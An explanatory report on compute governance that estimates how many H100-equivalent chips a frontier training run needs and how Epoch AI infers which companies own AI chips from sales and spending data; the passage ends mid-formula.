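# Counting the organisations that could train frontier AI systems, and using chip access to decide whom to oversee

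## Why regulators count AI chips

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the computing power it requires. "Compute" is short for computing power, and can mean either the total arithmetic that went into one AI model or the rate at which a set of machines can do arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few organisations own or rent that many. A government that wants to know who might build the next frontier model can therefore start by identifying the organisations that have enough chips.

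### Chips, clusters and fleets

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic behind AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon designs Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, which most estimates use as a yardstick, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

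A cluster is a set of AI chips linked by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. The chips are usually in one data centre, because distance slows the traffic between them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. It gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At the 2022 price, the chips alone would cost about $680 million.

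A fleet is all the AI chips that an organisation owns or rents, at every site and for every purpose. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. OpenAI owned very few of those chips. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, so the chip owner (the company with title to the hardware) and the chip user (the company whose work runs on it) are different organisations. The hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own most of the world's AI chips. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

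### FLOP and FLOP/s

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a count of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set two compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs measured in FLOP or FLOP/s. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP). Companies also had to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (FLOP/s) if it was in one data centre and had fast enough internal links.

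The size of a training run, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the chips sustain in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single chip would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers build clusters. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 per cent of the past growth in the size of training runs to using more chips, 33 per cent to longer runs and 27 per cent to faster chips.

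### The H100-equivalent and its weak point

Fleets contain chips of many makes and ages, so a raw count of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the hardware, converts the counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Bits measure the precision of the numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot work in 8-bit, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds.

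Peak performance is a flawed measure because it ignores the time a chip spends waiting for data, when it does no arithmetic. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in a large training run thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers choosing hardware, warns that memory bandwidth limits some chips that are advertised as having high FLOPS.

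Counting chips by peak speed can misstate how useful they are for training. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 designed around US export controls on China, has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and chip-to-chip links. Ten thousand H800s therefore count as the same number of H100e as ten thousand H100s, but would take longer to finish the same training run. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that Chinese developers got only 15 to 35 per cent of the H800's peak speed in the main phase of training, lower than the default in Epoch AI's own database. The count undervalues the H200, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes as essentially a memory-heavy H100, because peak speed doesn't reflect the extra memory.

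The gap is wider still when chips run finished models for users. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces a separate Epoch AI index for that work, which takes in memory and communication between chips as well as speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on this index, while 8-bit peak speed grew 2.6 times. According to a Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300, a recent chip, rates as high as eight H200s on the index but has a much smaller lead in peak speed. However, in a test on one real model, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted.

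The H100e is good enough for identifying companies that could train a frontier model when the gap between those with chips and those without is tenfold or more. It is a poor guide for organisations near the borderline, where a twofold difference in real performance decides whether they could train one.

### What a fleet is for

A developer uses its fleet of AI chips to test ideas in research experiments at various scales, to do the final training runs for the models it releases, and to run finished models for customers (inference).

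Final training runs take a surprisingly small share of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final runs took 9.6 per cent. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the cluster used to train a famous model may be a modest part of its developer's fleet, which matters to anyone drawing up a list of organisations to oversee. Denain and Wu thought their evidence was inconclusive on whether a follower that had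 learnt from the leaders what works could skip much of the experimenting.

Epoch AI estimates that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Hyperscalers rent chips to outside customers, supply their own AI laboratories, and run products such as the systems that choose advertisements at Google and Meta. Epoch AI says it does not know how these three uses rank by size. In another analysis, it concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A large fleet of chips therefore indicates that its holder may be able to train a frontier model, but not that it is doing so.

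### Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people

An AI system is the product of data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of them. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities and institutes, argue that compute is the best target, partly because it matters so much to AI progress. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because larger runs reliably gave better models. The researchers also argue that compute is practical to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and a concentrated supply chain produces it.

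Large clusters are hard to hide. In the 20,000-chip example, each server of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers need more than 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their builders need permits and an allocation of power from the grid. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They acknowledge that a determined owner could build underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run there.

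AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging its network or power cable. A chip running one user's work is also unavailable to anyone else at that moment. Information is harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm but failed, because anyone could copy the published method.

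Chips are also easier to measure than talent. An inspector can count them, and each model of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Citation counts, the usual proxy for scientific ability, differ by field and favour older researchers. The problem with peak speed weakens this argument but doesn't overturn it, because a chip's specifications are easy to establish even though it is hard to combine them into one number that suits every job.

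Some stages of the AI chip supply chain have very few firms. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues also reported that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's 2026 overview likewise describes concentrated manufacturing, with three suppliers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) making most of the fast memory. Design is less concentrated when Google's and Amazon's own chips are counted, with Nvidia holding about two-thirds of computing capacity. Huawei, with roughly 6 per cent of chips in 2025, relies on a separate manufacturing chain that US controls on TSMC do not reach, so a Western regulator can learn a great deal, but not everything, from a handful of suppliers.

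Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent "high" on none of them. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the examples support them fairly well.

The paper argues that regulators should oversee AI development, instead of waiting to police harmful uses as they do with most products, because a finished model is a file. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, anyone who obtains the file can pass it on, and a thief may be in a country where the regulator has no power. A model could also do damage inside the company that made it, before any customer has used it. During training, the developer still needs a conspicuous amount of hardware.

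### The targeting argument

Regulators could use access to chips to decide whom to oversee. The minimum cluster is the number of H100e needed to complete a chosen training run in a chosen time, and it has to be calculated for each run. A candidate actor is any organisation that has a minimum cluster or could rent one. If there are few candidate actors and chips can be counted, a regulator can find and watch those organisations at low cost and leave everyone else alone.

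Kembery (2024), in the Cambridge master's thesis *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls the assumptions behind this reasoning the "Big Compute" paradigm. Under this paradigm, data centres are so expensive that few actors build frontier models, which makes the regulator's work easier and spares firms that pose no threat. Sastry and colleagues write that only tens of organisations are at the frontier. They think public information usually gives a rough idea of who has a lot of compute, but is too coarse to rely on alone.

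The argument for counting AI chips combines an estimate of who could train a frontier system with a choice about whom to oversee. Evidence about chips, sites and contracts can show whether the estimate is right, while the choice depends on which risks the government cares about and what it wants to learn from the companies.

The estimate of who could train frontier AI and the case for using it to decide whom to oversee can fail independently. Suppose a government rightly wants to oversee the leading developers and draws up its list from flawless records of chip ownership. The list would include Microsoft and Amazon but omit OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use. Now suppose the estimate is perfect. It would include Oracle because of its enormous fleet of chips, but Oracle mainly rents them to others, so rules written for model developers would do little there. Kembery's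 worry is also about whom to oversee, since even an accurate list would miss the makers of small, cheap models if those models became dangerous.

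## How many chips a frontier training run needs

The minimum cluster comes from rearranging the formula for the size of a training run, with utilisation as the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice:

minimum cluster = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each H100 sustains 35 per cent of its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Each chip then performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,700 H100e, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, needs about 184,000.

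| Run length | Utilisation | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 35% | 3,700 | 37,000 | 184,000 |
| 60 days | 35% | 5,500 | 55,000 | 276,000 |
| 180 days | 35% | 1,800 | 18,000 | 92,000 |
| 90 days | 25% | 5,100 | 51,000 | 257,000 |
| 90 days | 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 | 129,000 |
| 60 days | 25% | 7,700 | 77,000 | 386,000 |
| 180 days | 50% | 1,300 | 13,000 | 64,000 |

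The chip counts in the last two rows differ sixfold. A developer that accepts a longer training run and keeps its chips busy could train a 10^26 model on 13,000 H100s, while one that rushes and uses its chips inefficiently would need 77,000. A regulator that looks only for clusters of 37,000 or more chips would miss the first developer.

Renting a minimum cluster is much cheaper than buying it. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 usually rents for about $2 an hour in the cloud. At that price, renting 37,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $160 million, while buying them at the 2022 price would cost roughly $1.3 billion. Rents then rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

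### Evidence for speed, utilisation and run length

Chip speed is the easiest input to establish. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit training, so rounding to 10^15 changes the number of chips needed by about 1 per cent. Their figure for 8-bit training is about 1.5 × 10^15, which would reduce the number of chips by a third, but only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit numbers.

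Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI's analysis of what drove the growth of training runs had utilisation figures for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation was rising by about 10 per cent a year. The worked example's 35 per cent is near the bottom of the usual range, so it slightly overstates the number of chips a well-run developer needs.

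Run lengths are better documented. In a sample of 38 large language models that were each among the five largest of their time, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months (with a range of about six to fourteen) don't make economic sense, because a developer could do better by starting later with better chips and algorithms. At nine months, a 10^26 run would need only about 12,000 H100e. Ninety days is therefore a fairly short run for a frontier model, and a regulator worried about missing an organisation should also check the figure for 180 days.

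### Estimating the size of a run

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so analysts have to estimate it. If a developer discloses the size of the model and its training data, analysts can count the operations directly. For most language models, the count is about six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it is trained on). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

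If the developer gives no such details, analysts can estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run by using the minimum-cluster formula in reverse. Failing that, they can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute and found it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as a factor of five.

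| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Minimum cluster, 90 days at 35% (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and run length | 7,700 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | 14,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 24,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier models | 55,000 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, run length and company statements | 169,000 |
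| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Company statements | 184,000 |

The estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images and a third-party estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, that comes to between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This hardware evidence is more direct, so GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is little better than a guess, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would need 18,000 to 73,000 H100e.

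Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a check on the formula. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. At that total, a 90-day run would need about 114,000 H100s, well below the 184,000 in the table. The lower number would require the chips to have averaged about 56 per cent of peak speed, which is above the usual range. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. On either figure, the run needed more than 100,000 H100e or much longer than 90 days.

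### Which run counts as the frontier

In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI had noted in May that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so there may have been larger runs. The 184,000 H100e in the worked example is therefore best read as the cluster needed to match the largest known run.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth would raise it from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need about 920,000 H100e over 90 days. Such a run would have used more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. It is more plausible a year later, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

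But the largest run often doesn't produce the best model. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23,000 H100e for 90 days. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its rivals' best models. A regulator that defined the frontier by the largest run would have left out developers whose models were as good as any.

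### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. The news outlet Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, to continue that pattern. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

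Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to advances in post-training, the further training a model gets after pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they learnt to make much better use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the older methods could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new ones. It treats the tenfold figure as rough, because the data were limited and the effect varies between benchmarks.

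OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time, because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI inferred this from outside the company, but it fits OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

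Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon match the compute used for pre-training. After that, further growth would make training runs larger, though a shortage of good training tasks could slow that growth. The forecast is reasonable, but it can't replace an estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

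Reinforcement learning also raises the number of chips needed for a given FLOP count, because it keeps chips less busy. The model spends much of its time generating attempts, and running a model uses a chip's arithmetic less fully than training it does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this phase in their main text, and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If half of a 10^26 FLOP run is pre-training at 35 per cent utilisation and the other half is reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, the minimum cluster for 90 days rises from 37,000 H100e to about 83,000.

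So it matters whether the FLOP total includes post-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the large pre-training run, because research on scaling had tied capability to pre-training compute and because regulators would otherwise have to measure a model again after every round of fine-tuning. That was sensible when post-training was 1 per cent of the total, but it is much harder to defend now. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI already allowed for post-training of up to 30 per cent of the base model's compute. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no settled rule on whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total.

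### A fixed line or one that moves

A regulator can set its threshold at a fixed number of FLOP, as most laws do, or at a share of the compute used in the largest run so far. A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 figure ranges from 61, if investment stalls, to 528, if investment grows rapidly and is spread across many developers.

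The number stays steadier if the threshold moves with the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Epoch AI projects a similar 11 a year for 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. These figures count models, and a list of organisations to oversee would be shorter because one developer can train several large models a year.

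In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) warned that compute thresholds might have to rise to stay focused on the most capable models. They projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025.

The moving line depends on the regulator knowing the size of the largest run. If that run is Grok 4's, a tenth of it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 18,000 H100e for 90 days. If some company has secretly trained a model five times larger, the line should be at 92,000 H100e. Older models also drop out of oversight as the line rises, though they are no less capable than before. To list the organisations, it makes sense to use a fixed line, including those with enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP (37,000 H100e), and to use the largest known run (184,000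 H100e) to pick out those that could match the leaders. Both numbers need revising as better estimates appear.

### Why developers need several times the minimum cluster

A company with only the minimum cluster could train one model in three months, with no computing power left for other work. Developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release, so final runs took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research spending on compute and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's.

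Those shares give an estimate of the total number of chips a developer needs. Suppose a developer does one final run of 10^26 FLOP a year. The run occupies 37,000 H100e for 90 days, an average of about 9,000 over the year. If that is 9.6 per cent of the developer's research compute, all of its research needs about 94,000 H100e, or 2.6 times the minimum cluster. If inference takes up as much compute as research, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, the fleet comes to about 190,000, or five times the minimum. At MiniMax's share, research alone needs about 40,000, barely more than the minimum. Spending is a poor measure of FLOP but the right measure for estimating fleet size, because a developer pays for a rented chip by the hour whether or not the chip is busy.

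OpenAI's figure depends on how many years its research compute costs were spread over. Reports put its 2024 costs at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. A longer period would raise the total and make the share spent on final runs even smaller.

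At the end of 2025, the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks each used between 615,000 and 1.74 million H100e, about three to nine times the minimum of 184,000 needed to match Grok 4. These companies compete at the frontier and serve large numbers of customers. A government project, or a company content to copy proven methods, might manage with little more than the minimum. A regulator should therefore use the minimum to decide who could train a frontier model, and the larger fleet sizes to judge who is likely to keep doing so.

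### Whether the chips must be at one site

Some single data centres are large enough for any known training run. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or over 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That data centre could finish a run as large as Grok 4's in about five weeks.

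But developers can spread a run over several sites. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models says that Gemini Ultra was trained on chips in more than one data centre, joined by Google's own network. The chips at each site jointly trained a copy of the model, and the sites combined the updates computed from different batches of data. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It also expects that developers may distribute training across more clusters once runs reach their economic limit of about nine months.

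This kind of training needs fast private links between large sites, unlike pooling scattered chips over the internet. A test that looks at one data centre at a time can miss developers who train this way. The cluster threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^20 FLOP/s, equals about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. That many chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 33 days. A developer with 90,000 H100s at each of two linked sites would have had no single cluster above the threshold, yet the two sites together could nearly have matched Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. To find out who has a minimum cluster, a regulator has to add up the large sites that one developer can link together.

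## Estimating who owns the chips from sales figures

To find the organisations with a minimum cluster, a regulator needs to know how many chips exist and who has them. Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales for each model or name the buyers. But the largest sellers are listed companies that report revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI starts from those reports. Its AI Chip Sales database estimates how many chips each designer has sold since 2022, and AI Chip Owners divides them among the buyers.

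### From revenue to a number of chips

Most of the work goes into counting Nvidia's chips, because they provide most of the world's AI computing power. According to its *Methodology* for the sales database, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using executives' remarks on each quarter's results, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

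In Nvidia's 2025 financial year (February 2024 to January 2025), for example, its data-centre division had revenue of $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products and the rest from networking. Software and cloud services made up a few per cent of the computing revenue, which leaves about $99 billion for hardware. The H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, brought in about $13 billion, and the new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the last quarter. Nearly all of the remaining $75 billion came from the H100 and H200.

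| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 1 | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | 2.5 | 0.75 million |

The total is about 3.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model samples prices and revenue shares from ranges instead of using single values. Its results for calendar 2024, which ends a month earlier, total about 3.3 million (Epoch AI, *AI chip production*).

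Prices are the least certain input. Reports of the H100's price in 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000, and often didn't make clear whether that covered a bare chip or a chip plus its share of a complete server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for that year. At those prices, $75 billion buys between 2.3 million and 3 million chips.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against one set of totals published by Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15 per cent too low, and because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, its total is about 7 per cent too low in H100e. Epoch AI did not fully resolve the difference, but suspects that it assigned some Blackwell revenue to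 the older chips or set the Blackwell price slightly too high.

### Chips that never reach the open market

Google did not sell its TPUs to outsiders in these years, so it has no TPU sales to report. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google.

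To convert that spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make from the prices of silicon wafers, memory and packaging, and then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps 60 per cent of the sale price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. The TPUv7, the latest model in the data, costs roughly $5,000 to make, and Epoch AI's median estimate of its price is $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50 per cent more TPUv7s.

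Even at the higher price, TPUs are cheap for their speed. A TPUv7 costs Google about $5,200 per H100e, while Nvidia's B300 costs its buyers about $17,000 per H100e, so $12 billion of TPUs provides as much peak speed as about $39 billion of B300s. Ranking companies by chip spending would therefore badly understate Google's position.

Epoch AI greatly overestimated shipments of Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 it put the total at about 2.5 million and said in its data that it was "relatively confident" the total had passed 2 million. It had estimated the number of chips at two large Amazon data centres and guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. In early February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction in March. At about two-thirds of an H100 each, 1.4 million Trainium2 chips come to roughly 940,000 H100e.

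The *Changelog* also records a January revision that raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent but the estimated number of units by only 5 per cent. Experts had convinced Epoch AI that Google moved to newer models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Because computing power depends on the mix of models, a count of units can be nearly right when the count of H100e is well off.

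AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so Epoch AI has to separate them. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from about 200,000 chips, from the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI adopted the higher figure, which comes to about 530,000 H100e, because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail.

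Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e from the designers combined by the end of 2025, more than half during that year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives an earlier total of over 15 million, which dates from 8 January 2026, before Nvidia had reported its sales for November and December. Both totals leave out some smaller lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these omissions probably come to less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

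### Dividing Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers

Nvidia doesn't publish a list of its final customers. Its filings give the revenue shares of its largest buyers without naming them, but many of those buyers are manufacturers such as Dell and Foxconn, which build the chips into servers for someone else. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners database instead uses Nvidia's remarks to investors about the share of data-centre revenue that comes, directly or through such intermediaries, from its largest end customers. Nvidia estimates that share from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

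The share has stayed near half since 2024, but Nvidia has changed the group of customers it describes. For the quarters ending in January and July 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" made up about 50 per cent. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta was not a cloud provider, and including it would bring the share to about 60 per cent. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50 per cent, which its finance chief said meant the top five. The hyperscalers' share therefore fell over the year, from about 60 per cent to slightly over 50 per cent.

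To split the total among the companies, Epoch AI combines two sets of analysts' estimates. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes sales of gaming chips, and the hyperscalers are unlikely to buy those in quantity. Data centres brought in about 88 per cent of revenue in 2024, so a company that accounted for 9.5 per cent of total revenue accounted for about 11 per cent of data-centre revenue (9.5 ÷ 0.88). The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought.

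| Company | Bloomberg: share of all Nvidia revenue, to January 2025 | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Adopted share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Adopted share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

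The last column is mostly Epoch AI's own judgement, because it had no analysts' estimates for most of 2025. It chose shares consistent with Nvidia's statements and each company's spending. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it scaled all five shares down to total 53 per cent.

### Checking the shares against capital spending

Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) but don't say how much of it goes on AI chips. The figures are most useful for Microsoft and Meta, which mainly use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that if Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is implausible when Meta's budget was growing quickly because of AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of the share to 13 per cent.

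The result looks plausible for all three companies checked. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was roughly $200 billion, so Meta's 13 per cent would be $26 billion, or 36 per cent of its $72 billion of capital spending. Microsoft's 21 per cent would be $42 billion, or 38 per cent of about $110 billion. Oracle's 7 to 8 per cent would be $14 to 16 billion, or 40 to 46 per cent of about $35 billion. Oracle's higher percentage makes sense because it leases its data centres and spends most of its budget on the equipment inside them.

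But this check can only catch large errors. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11 per cent for Meta and 18 per cent for Microsoft, and it considered those results consistent with the analysts' figures too. The method is even less informative for Google and Amazon, because Google also builds data centres for its TPUs and a large minority of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. For those two, Epoch AI relies on press reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems by January 2025. Ten billion dollars is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, although the buyers delayed or cancelled some of the orders.

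### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

Hyperscalers pay less per chip than other customers, so a given share of Nvidia's revenue corresponds to a larger share of its chips. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay about 5 to 10 per cent less than neoclouds for comparable servers. Epoch AI derives a correction from the average price. Suppose ordinary customers pay a price P, hyperscalers get a discount d, and hyperscalers take a share h of the market. Then:

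average price = h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h × d)

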